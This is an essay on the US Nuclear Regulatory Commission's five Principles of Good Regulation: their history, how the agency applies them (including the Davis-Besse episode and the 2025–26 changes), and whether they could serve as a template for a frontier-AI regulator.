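# The NRC's Principles of Good Regulation as a template for AI regulators

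## What are the NRC's five principles, and where did they come from?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency responsible for the safety of civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials. Five commissioners head the agency. Its staff license and inspect nuclear facilities, enforce safety rules and plan for emergencies, according to the NRC's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026). In January 1991 the Commission adopted five Principles of Good Regulation: independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. These are standards for the NRC's own conduct, not for that of reactor operators. Other nuclear regulators have adopted similar lists, and some people who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now point to the NRC as a model. The NRC was sixteen years old when it adopted the principles, and much of their text makes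 sense only as a reply to complaints about the agency and its predecessor.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the split of 1974

In 1946 Congress made nuclear technology a near-total government monopoly and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the field to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing the weapons programme, encouraging a commercial nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, the NRC historian J. Samuel Walker (2000) writes that these jobs were in many respects incompatible, especially inside one agency. The AEC put weapons and promoting the industry first, and by his account the public slowly lost confidence in it on safety as a result.

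AEC officials cared about safety, if only because they knew that an accident could destroy the young industry. They also worried that too much regulation would hold it back. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might kill a great benefit to mankind. The following year a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design much less familiar than the water-cooled kind, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC granted a construction permit even though its own panel of outside experts had reported having too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

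By the early 1970s the AEC faced disputes over emergency cooling systems, warm water from power plants, low-level radiation and waste disposal. One critic compared its double role to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told an industry audience that year to stop expecting the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles, and said the agency would act as a referee.

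The final push to divide the AEC came partly from people who wanted more reactors sooner. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, Walker writes, presumably speed it up. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report on the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, gave a different reason, which was growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating an industry and developing technology for it. Congress passed the act that October. It abolished the AEC and declared that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. Weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power went to what is now the Department of Energy, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* page explains. Regulation went to the NRC, which began work in 1975. From the start,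 the NRC therefore had to satisfy both people who thought the AEC too friendly to industry and people who wanted faster licensing.

### What the principles commit the NRC to

Each principle has a one-word name and a short paragraph of explanation. Summaries usually give only each paragraph's opening sentence, which is the blandest part. The full text is on the NRC's *Values* page, which the agency last reviewed in March 2026.

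Under the independence principle, only the highest standards of "ethical performance and professionalism" should influence regulation. However, independence "does not imply ...", and the NRC must openly seek facts and opinions from licensees (the companies that hold its licences) and interested members of the public. It must consider public interests that may conflict, base its decisions on an unbiased assessment of all the information, and document them "with reasons explicitly stated". Outsiders can check this last commitment more easily than the others, because they can see whether a decision has written reasons.

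Oddly, the paragraph never specifies whom the regulator should be independent of. It doesn't mention the president or Congress, and it mentions licensees only as a source of information. When the NRC's historian, Tom Wellock, wrote about the principles on the agency's blog for their twenty-fifth anniversary, one reader objected that the words under "independence" had nothing to do with independence and belonged under "professionalism". The reader was partly right, because the paragraph describes how an independent official behaves but offers no protection to an official under pressure. Still, the objection goes too far, since unbiased decisions are a large part of what people want from an independent regulator.

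Under the principle of openness, nuclear regulation is "the public's business", and the NRC must conduct it publicly and candidly. It must inform people and give them the chance to take part in its processes "as required by law", which ties the promise of participation to whatever rights the statutes already give. The NRC also commits to keeping channels open to Congress, other agencies, licensees, the public and nuclear authorities abroad.

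Much of the NRC's efficiency principle is about competence. The agency aims for the "highest technical and managerial competence" and undertakes to keep evaluating and upgrading its abilities. It owes this to taxpayers, electricity customers and licensees. Regulation should also be in proportion to "the degree of risk reduction" it achieves, so a burdensome rule that barely lowers the risk of an accident is a bad rule even if it does no harm. Only when several options would be effective should the NRC choose the one that uses the fewest resources. Decisions should also come "without undue delay". The principle sets no deadline, and "undue" leaves room for a delay that an open safety question justifies.

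Under the clarity principle, regulations should be coherent, logical and practical, and the agency's positions should be easy to understand and apply. There should also be a "clear nexus" between each regulation and the agency's goals, so in practice anyone should be able to ask what a rule is for and get an answer.

Under the reliability principle, the NRC should base its rules on the best available research and operating experience. It should also allow for technological uncertainty, interactions between systems and differences among licensees, so as to keep risks "at an acceptably low level". Once established, rules should not be "unjustifiably in a state of transition", and the NRC should apply them as written, promptly and fairly, so that operators can plan. These aims can conflict, because new knowledge is the best reason to change a rule. The word "unjustifiably" lets the NRC change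 a rule if it can justify doing so, but the drafters didn't specify how strong the justification must be.

They also gave no order of priority among the five. Consulting everyone and writing out its reasons slows a regulator down, and the NRC offers no formula for such conflicts beyond "appropriately balancing the interests" of the public, licensees and others while ensuring safety and security.

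### Who wrote them, and which complaints they answered

Kenneth Rogers, one of the NRC's five commissioners, first proposed a set of principles in 1989. Gail Marcus, who worked for him at the time, recalls the drafting in a blog post, *Principles of Good Regulation* (2010). At a staff meeting about how the NRC saw its role, and how others saw it, Rogers said the agency ought to spell out the principles that should guide its behaviour. He offered a few ideas and assigned Marcus to develop them. She then went back and forth between Rogers, the other commissioners' assistants and senior managers, and they argued over every phrase, including which words should be headings and which belonged in the explanations.

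Marcus describes what she and Rogers were trying to fix. They had met too many people, inside and outside the NRC, who took independence to mean isolation. They wanted the agency and its licensees to focus their attention where the risk was. They also knew that a major complaint from industry was that the NRC's requirements kept changing, and they wrote the sentence about rules in transition in response.

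Licensees were making such complaints formally in the same period. The NRC had sent a team to collect their views for its Regulatory Impact Survey, and a 1990 letter in the NRC's files concludes from the responses that existing programmes needed to change. The same group had already urged the NRC's staff to treat the findings as they would expect a licensee to treat a fault, by looking at all the information and finding the root cause.

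Chairman Kenneth Carr, a retired vice admiral who had led the Commission since July 1989, announced the principles to all employees on 17 January 1991. The NRC printed posters of the full text. Marcus writes that over the years she saw fewer of the posters on the walls and heard the principles mentioned less, until several speakers brought them up at the agency's annual conference in 2010.

Her post drew a comment signed by Peter Crane, a retired NRC lawyer who had joined the agency ten weeks after its creation and stayed until 1999. Crane wrote that Rogers and his helpers had lifted the sentence about isolation from "Arm's-Length Regulation", a notice that Crane had written and an earlier chairman, Lando Zech, had sent to all staff. (He took no pride in this, and called the principles propaganda.) Critics were then accusing the NRC of "coziness with industry", and Crane argued in the notice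 that regulators still had to talk to industry constantly. His blog comment was written from memory more than twenty years later, and he could only date the notice to "probably about 1987". Still, he names the document and the chairman who issued it, and nothing in Marcus's account rules out his version. If he is right, the sentence was first written to defend contact with industry when the public suspected there was too much of it. That doesn't make the sentence wrong, since a regulator that never talks to the companies it oversees will know little about their plants, but it does mean that the clause can be used to excuse coziness as well as to prevent isolation.

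Wellock (2016) groups the principles by the criticism they answered, in slides for a talk titled *Principles of Good Regulation*. Independence, openness and reliability respond to critics in the 1960s and 1970s who attacked federal regulators as secretive and too close to the industries they oversaw. Efficiency and clarity, along with reliability again, respond to the push for deregulation in the 1980s by governments in the United States, West Germany, Britain and Japan. By then the NRC had adopted the backfit rule, which limits when it may impose new requirements on plants it has already licensed, and was moving from detailed prescriptions towards rules based on estimates of risk. Wellock also cites some concerns of late 1989, among them the distance between the commissioners and their staff, and the end of the Cold War, which brought the NRC into contact with more regulators abroad.

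His scheme explains why reliability appears twice. Half of that paragraph, on knowledge and low risk, addresses people worried about safety, and the other half, on stability, addresses people trying to run a plant. The scheme fits independence less well. The heading reflects a concern of the 1970s, but on both Marcus's and Crane's accounts the clause about isolation was written to counter a misunderstanding, or an accusation, from the 1980s. The principles are a settlement between two groups of critics who wanted different things from the NRC, and sometimes a single paragraph addresses both.

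### Why safety is not on the list

Readers often notice that safety is not among the NRC's five principles. The reader who objected to the wording on independence also told Wellock that the NRC had left out safety, the most important principle. Wellock replied that the principles first appeared in the summary of the NRC's five-year plan for 1991–1995, after a mission statement that already gave the agency its duty to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The plan presented the principles as "the conditions necessary to ensure safety".

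This seems a fair answer, and it matters to anyone who wants to borrow the list, because the principles alone do not specify what a regulator should protect or how much risk it should accept. An agency whose mission was to expand an industry could still be independent, open, efficient, clear and reliable. The mission can also change while the principles stay the same. In January 2025 the NRC rewrote its mission statement to include "efficient and reliable" licensing, and its *Mission Alignment* (2025) report to Congress keeps the five principles unchanged as guidance beneath the new statement.

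### Similar lists elsewhere

Wellock writes that the principles now "form the basis of regulatory regimes throughout the world". The evidence is strong for at least one country, South Korea. In September 1994 its Ministry of Science and Technology issued a *Nuclear Safety Policy Statement* with the same five headings in a slightly different order and several of the same phrases, including "nexus between regulations and agency goals and objectives". The statement does not mention the NRC, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Its paragraph on independence also fills the gap in the American text by calling for a regulator that is functionally separate from the bodies that develop nuclear energy and free of political interference.

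The case is weaker elsewhere. Britain's Better Regulation Task Force devised five principles in 1997 and, as a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1998), published them the following January as "principles of good regulation". They are proportionality, accountability, consistency, transparency and targeting. The title and the number match the NRC's. Transparency resembles openness, and proportionality resembles the NRC's clause about risk reduction. Independence is missing, though, and the British list was meant for government regulation in general. The Mandelkern Group's *Final Report*, written for the European Union and its member states, has seven principles, beginning with necessity, proportionality and subsidiarity. Wellock's slides include further examples from Ireland, Alberta and an international federation of midwives. The slides also show that several governments were under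 pressure in the 1980s to make regulation lighter and more predictable, and officials facing the same complaints could have arrived at similar words independently.

A more recent nuclear example falls somewhere in between. *The Characteristics of a Trusted Nuclear Regulator* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024) describes five pairs of qualities, such as "open and transparent" and "competent and credible", based on a literature review, a survey and interviews. It says independence "does not mean working in isolation", which is very close to the NRC's wording, and it thanks an NRC official, Dan Dorman, among other contributors. But it defines independence as freedom from control or influence by pressure groups, government or industry, and says it should be "clearly established in law", neither of which the NRC's principle mentions.

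## How does the NRC apply its principles, and does it live up to them?

The principles are neither a statute nor a regulation. In 2025 the NRC instructed its staff to keep applying them "unfailingly", but nobody can take the agency to court for breaking one. Their practical force comes from procedures, some of which the NRC can change far more easily than others.

### The procedures behind each principle

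Reliability has the firmest legal basis because the backfit rule, which covers changes to a licensed plant's design, equipment or operating procedures, is a binding federal regulation. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the NRC must first carry out a "systematic and documented analysis". It can impose the change only if the analysis shows that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs to the plant. For example, if the staff wanted older plants to install an extra backup pump, they would have to show that the pump would make the plants substantially safer, not just slightly safer, and that the improvement justified the costs.

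NRC guidance makes two exceptions, letting staff skip the full analysis when a plant needs the change to comply with existing requirements or to give the public adequate protection. Staff must still document the purpose of the change and their basis for using the exception. In August 1987 a federal appeals court held that an earlier version of the rule violated the Atomic Energy Act by letting the NRC consider economic costs, according to the summary in ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC revised the rule the following year, and it can no longer excuse a plant from providing adequate protection because of cost.

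The law also requires some of the NRC's openness. Statutes require the commissioners to meet in public unless an exemption applies, give people whom a licence would affect the right to ask for a hearing, and oblige the NRC to publish proposed rules for comment. The NRC also keeps an online library of its documents and holds public meetings with licensees. Comments sometimes change a rule. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to let companies support their applications with test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 submissions and, in reply, spelled out that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. But the agency has some room to limit this openness. In 2026 it streamlined the mandatory hearings on reactor licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

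The NRC pursues efficiency mainly through risk-informed regulation, which sets the strictness of rules and inspections partly by the estimated probability and consequences of accidents. Engineers work through the chains of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how likely each one is, and concentrate on the equipment and procedures that contribute most to the risk. Some of this approach is in regulations, and much of it is in guidance and policy. The Commission used this reasoning in March 2026 when it voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with other changes, some of them still proposals, the vote would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance since 2000. Reducing inspections on those grounds is a fair use of the principle as long as the improvement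 didn't depend on the inspections.

The NRC pursues clarity mostly through documents that bind nobody outside the agency. It publishes the review plans its staff use, so applicants can see in advance what reviewers will check and what they would accept. It also issues regulatory guides, each describing one acceptable way to meet a rule. Licensees can choose another way if they show that it works. A June 2026 guide on evaluating changes to a plant is typical. *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* explains that licensees generally don't have to follow it, and that the NRC's backfit policy would apply if the agency tried to use it to impose a new requirement.

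Independence has the weakest legal basis of the five principles. Its main mechanism is formal dissent by staff. An employee who disagrees with a document under review can refuse to concur and attach written objections, which stay with the document as it goes up the management chain. Once the agency has settled on a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. As the NRC described the process in early March 2026, a panel of three people, one of them chosen by the employee, reviews the issue, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top manager. Staff must follow the NRC's (2020) directive on non-concurrence, but it is internal policy, which the agency can rewrite without issuing a regulation. An NRC engineer who thinks a plant is unsafe therefore relies mainly on an internal procedure, whereas a company that objects to a new safety requirement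 can point to a regulation. Employees also have a separate right to take safety concerns to the NRC's Inspector General or to Congress.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

In early 2001, operators of nuclear plants similar to Davis-Besse in Ohio found cracks running around some of the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could eject the nozzle, and the reactor could then lose its cooling water. On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked the twelve most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November it had resolved the issue with eleven of them. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown due to start on 30 March 2002.

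NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. They had good reason to expect cracks, which had been found at all six other plants from the same manufacturer. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the draft to the agency's top manager and wrote in an accompanying memo that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run past December without inspections. The draft reached the commissioners on 21 November, and eight days later the director decided not to issue it.

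The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reconstructed those days in a report of 30 December 2002. On about 27 November a senior manager told FirstEnergy that the commissioners had a draft order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and take other precautions. On 28 November, after a public meeting with the company, roughly a dozen NRC staff met in private and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to go ahead with the order rather than accept the offer. The second vote was only on whether a nozzle failure or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was unlikely. The director then spoke to the three, who told him they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent.

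Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspections found cracks in five nozzles, fewer and smaller than the staff had cautiously estimated. During repairs, the company found damage the NRC hadn't been looking for, a cavity about five inches long and six inches deep that corrosion had eaten into the steel lid. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held in the cooling water there. GAO (2004), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates the discovery to 7 March and calls it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

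Bell made five findings:

- A wish to lessen the financial impact on FirstEnergy had driven the delay "in large part". This fitted the NRC's goal of reducing unnecessary burden on licensees, but it went against the purpose of the August request.
- The December deadline had no scientific basis. When the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be worse than 31 December, the staff had no good answer.
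- The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when it only needed to lack reasonable assurance of safety.
- The director told investigators he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Every office that reviewed the draft had agreed to it, and the agency's lawyers had no objection.
- The staff did not fully understand FirstEnergy's precautions when they accepted them, and did not document why they did so. The NRC sent the company its written reasons on 2 December 2002, a year late.

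NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) replied to Bell's report nine days later, on behalf of a unanimous Commission, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted the last finding in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff weighed costs only after agreeing that there was no significant safety concern, that the August request had always allowed plants to argue for a later date, and that the inspections proved the staff right about the cracks. He also called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about at the time.

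Meserve is right about hindsight, because the staff were deciding about cracks and their forecast of the cracks held up. His defence of how they reached the decision is weaker. The unanimous vote he relies on was the second one, on a narrower question. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the walls of the cooling system, and FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. The NRC's guide to risk-informed decisions sets five tests, and the staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of them. They expected it to pass the remaining test, which allows only a minimal increase in the risk of core damage. But GAO's auditors wrote in a draft that the estimated risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts, and the NRC (2004) replied that this was "not factually correct".

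In this case, the efficiency principle supported sparing the company an expensive shutdown if six more weeks of operation added very little risk, but the reliability principle called for the NRC to enforce its written requirements promptly and decisively. The principles can't settle that conflict, and reasonable people could have decided either way. But the independence principle requires the NRC to document its decisions "with reasons explicitly stated", and the NRC plainly failed to do so. It had no list of who attended the private meeting and no record of how they voted.

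### Are the principles propaganda?

Peter Crane, a retired NRC lawyer who says he wrote the line about isolation, thinks the principles are worse than useless. In his comment on Marcus's post, *Principles of Good Regulation*, he calls them "propaganda, nothing more, nothing less". He writes that the NRC tends to confuse rhetoric with deeds, and that if the principles have changed its behaviour at all, they have probably fostered a "smug self-satisfaction" that makes its own faults harder to see. Marcus concedes that people could find times when the NRC fell short, but argues that the principles helped staff focus on the behaviour that mattered and put the rest of the world "on notice" about what to expect from the agency.

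Davis-Besse is some evidence against Marcus's account. Bell and Meserve argued over documentation, cost and the burden of proof, which the principles all address, but neither cited them. If the principles were a working standard for judging the NRC, this was an obvious occasion to use them. Outsiders have used them at other times, though. Marcus describes a nuclear company's chief executive who cited them at the NRC's 2010 conference to argue that the agency should take the time to get licence amendments right, so that companies could depend on the amendments.

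The charge of complacency is harder to test. Meserve's reply to Bell was defensive, but by then the NRC had published a long report on its own failure to catch the corrosion, which a complacent agency would have been less likely to do. Crane seems right that the list has little effect by itself, but there isn't much evidence that it makes the NRC worse.

### Presidential control since 2025

The NRC has largely lost its status as an independent agency, meaning one whose heads the president can by statute remove only for stated causes. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review, which earlier presidents had not required. The dates in the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) are now subject to review by the White House budget office.

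On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. It calls for a final decision within eighteen months on applications to build and run a new reactor, and within one year on applications to keep an existing reactor running. To enforce these deadlines, it also calls for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants. The NRC can still refuse a licence, but fixed deadlines remove much of its discretion over what counts as "undue delay". Trump also directed the NRC to count "facilitating nuclear power" as part of its mission and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which recalls the AEC's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress had moved partway in this direction when it told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to regulate efficiently and not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

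In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the president may remove officials who exercise his authority.

Three former chairs, Stephen Burns, Allison Macfarlane and Meserve, have objected to the administration's approach. Their main concern is independence. A regulator under political pressure may approve something unsafe, and the public has less reason to trust even its sound decisions. Meserve strongly defended the NRC's staff over Davis-Besse, so he is not a habitual critic of the agency.

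A year after Hanson's dismissal, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) took away most of the legal argument against it. By law, the president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the justices held 6–3 that this limit violates the separation of powers. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, because otherwise voters can't hold the president responsible for what those officials do. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* confirms that the Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind such limits. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception in *Trump v. Cook*, reasoning that the Fed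 doesn't exercise executive power.

*Slaughter* did not decide the NRC's case. But the NRC's statute protects its commissioners from dismissal in the same words as the FTC's, and the NRC writes binding rules, grants licences and punishes violations, much as the FTC makes and enforces rules in its own field. NRC commissioners are therefore unlikely to keep their protection, and a president can now probably dismiss one for voting against a reactor.

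The independence principle doesn't mention the president, so the NRC can accept White House review, lose a commissioner and still affirm all five principles. Supporters of the change can argue that under the old arrangement, voters had no direct way to remove commissioners who regulated badly. That is a serious argument about who should control a regulator, but it does less to address the former chairs' worry about safety, because a reactor's safety doesn't depend on who won an election.

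### The 2026 rewrite

Executive Order 14300 also began a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives a timetable of nine months for proposals and eighteen for final rules. The agency missed the nine-month deadline for some of the rules. In March 2026 officials said they were on target to finish by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but the NRC was still proposing rules that summer. It announced the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order on 22 October.

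On 1 July 2026 the NRC issued the broadest proposal, a 553-page document. Patel (2026) suggests in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. POWER Magazine counts 17 measures in it, covering areas such as emergency preparedness, quality assurance, site selection and the legal definition of "construction". One would let developers start building parts of a plant that have little effect on safety once the NRC has accepted their application for review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Another rule on the NRC's list would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that warned the AEC in 1956 about the fast breeder reactor near Detroit.

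Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chairman, defends the rewrite by arguing that the old rules "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". Developers also want to start construction earlier. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes advanced reactors, gives an example of how slowly the agency used to change its rules. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule suited to new reactor designs. The staff produced a draft that the Alliance considered "flawed but fixable", the commissioners demanded major changes in March 2024, and the NRC finished the rule in March 2026. The commissioners demanded those changes before Trump's order, so they did not need one to correct their staff.

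Under the reliability principle, outdated rules are a good reason for change. Replacing so many at once is harder to reconcile with the principle's promise of stability, even for companies that like the new rules, because a later president could order another rewrite just as quickly. The backfit rule would only partly protect against this, because it sets no test for removing an old requirement.

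The NRC has also changed its dissent process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had urged it to match its response to the safety significance of each disagreement, and Congress had asked for something similar in the ADVANCE Act. In March 2026 the agency introduced much shorter time limits and a screening tool that ranks each dissent by its importance for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that a non-concurrence used to take 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days, which the NRC did not always meet, to between 11 and 21. Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make the reviews less thorough.

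The new limits might have helped at Davis-Besse. The staff there were arguing over a few weeks of operation, and a dissent that took 135 business days to resolve would have ended long after the plant shut down. The screening tool is more worrying, because it relies on someone judging early how serious a problem is. One NRC engineer told Bell's investigators that corrosion of the reactor lid "was not on the radar screen".

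## Who wants an AI regulator like the NRC, and what would the principles ask of it?

In the summer of 2026, as the NRC lost most of its protection from the president, prominent Americans were proposing it as a model for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many people wanted regulation of some kind by then. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate's leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits, all on the same day. People who cite nuclear regulation in this debate borrow quite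 different things from it.

### What the proposals borrow

Some proposals for an AI regulator borrow the NRC's structure. In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI safety agency modeled on the NRC. In September Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, outlined a similar body in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). He cites the NRC alongside the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He prefers the NRC's original structure, an independent commission with several members, to the EPA's single head inside the executive branch. He argues that five members would deliberate more and that independence would reduce political pressure.

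Sunstein's proposed commission could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write binding rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and it might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Courts could review its rules and penalties. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI companies and whether it should charge them for its upkeep. Licensing is most of what the NRC does, so the commission might be structured like the NRC but lack its main power.

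Sunstein also doubts that the commission could lawfully be independent, because he thinks Congress probably can't protect its members from dismissal after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, though he doesn't rule it out. As a fallback, a president could publicly promise to remove them only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. However, a president with a strong reason to break the promise probably would, and that is when the members would most need protection.

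*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes the regulator that would work most like the NRC, though it doesn't cite the NRC. It calls for a commission with staggered terms and a near-even split between the parties, and gives the Securities and Exchange Commission as its example. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing). Large data centres and people building applications on licensed models would also need licences. The commission could also order dangerous models shut down.

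Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, argue that delegating oversight to an expert licensing agency has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power, but that AI is harder to check against rules. A reactor's designers specify how thick a pipe should be, and an inspector can measure the pipe. A deep learning system's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a specification of that kind, and its developers can't determine it by inspecting the finished model. Testers can try thousands of requests and still miss one that produces something dangerous.

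Judge and his co-authors would keep the expert agency anyway. They want a single authority that issues licences, requires companies to disclose their training data and modelling, and can intervene quickly. They also want formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will behave within set limits. Such proofs are hard to produce for today's opaque models, so they want governments to contain these models' risks while supporting research into provably safe designs. Their agency would therefore spend its early years licensing systems it couldn't fully check.

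*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows only a mechanism from the NRC. It proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. The NRC's version is the resident inspector, who is stationed permanently at a plant. The attraction for AI is that examiners could review safeguards while a company was still building a model.

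None of these proposals adopts the NRC's five principles, and no published plan for an AI regulator appears to adopt them by name. Khanna and Sunstein cite the agency without endorsing its principles. The nearest equivalent is a shorter list from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Excellence in a Dynamic World* (2026), he wants regulators to show integrity, engagement and competence, including when they use AI themselves.

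Others would avoid a new federal agency. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a watchdog like FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

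### Is the NRC the right agency to copy?

The most systematic attempt to find precedents is *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It scored US federal agencies on five criteria that seemed relevant to advanced AI. Sixteen regulators ranked in the top 5% overall, with the EPA first and the NRC ninth. The scores below are percentiles, so 98 means an agency scored higher than about 98% of the others.

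| Criterion | What the researchers counted | NRC | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensiveness | Terms implying a restriction in the agency's regulations | 97 | 100 |
| Expertise | Share of employees with a doctorate | 88 | 96 |
| Enforcement | Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 | 48 | 98 |
| Risk assessment | Terms about assessing risk in the regulations | 98 | 99 |
| Uncertainty assessment | Terms about assessing uncertainty in the regulations | 98 | 100 |
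| Overall | All five combined | 98 | 100 |

The EPA is further ahead than percentiles show. On a scale from 0 to 1 that preserves the relative distances between agencies, the EPA scores 1, the Federal Reserve is second at 0.54, and the average is 0.03.

These are rough measures. Counting words in regulations shows what an agency writes about, not how well it does the work. Counting fines probably underrates the NRC, whose strongest threat is to close a plant. The researchers also dropped a sixth criterion, attention to unlikely but catastrophic events, because they couldn't get valid results. A nuclear regulator would have its best claim to be a model for AI on that criterion. The study is good evidence that the NRC, the EPA and the financial regulators are worth examining, but it presents them as candidates for case studies and does not endorse them or offer a definitive ranking.

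*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the comparison is with the invention of the bomb, deterrence, arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and only a newer group of researchers looks at domestic safety regulation. Some of them treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints, but they tend to recommend adapting these agencies' methods. Their reasons are close to those of Judge and colleagues: AI models are opaque, private companies control them, and it may be unclear what "safe" means.

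Critics of the analogy usually reply that AI is software, spreads easily and changes much faster than reactors do. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity, because nuclear history also provides concepts and examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This seems right. The AEC, for example, got into trouble because it promoted and policed the same industry, which could happen with any technology. But Hatz included only works intended to draw lessons from the nuclear field, so her sample leans towards people who already found the comparison useful.

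### What the principles would require of an AI regulator

*Independence* would first require the agency to publish its reasons each time it cleared a model, delayed it or ordered changes, including any staff advice it had rejected. It would also log its meetings with developers and any votes taken in private meetings, which the NRC failed to do over Davis-Besse. It would have to talk to developers constantly, since they hold most of the evidence about their own models, but it should run the most important tests itself. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review suggest a similar division, with private auditors checking a company's governance and security while a public body evaluates the models where safety is critical.

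The NRC also refuses to act as a consultant. It expects applicants to propose their own methods, then judges whether these meet its rules. An AI regulator that had helped a company design its safeguards would find it awkward to reject them later. A new version of the principle should also require separation from the bodies that promote the technology and freedom from political interference, both of which South Korea's version includes and the NRC's leaves out. The AI regulator's staff should own no shares in AI companies.

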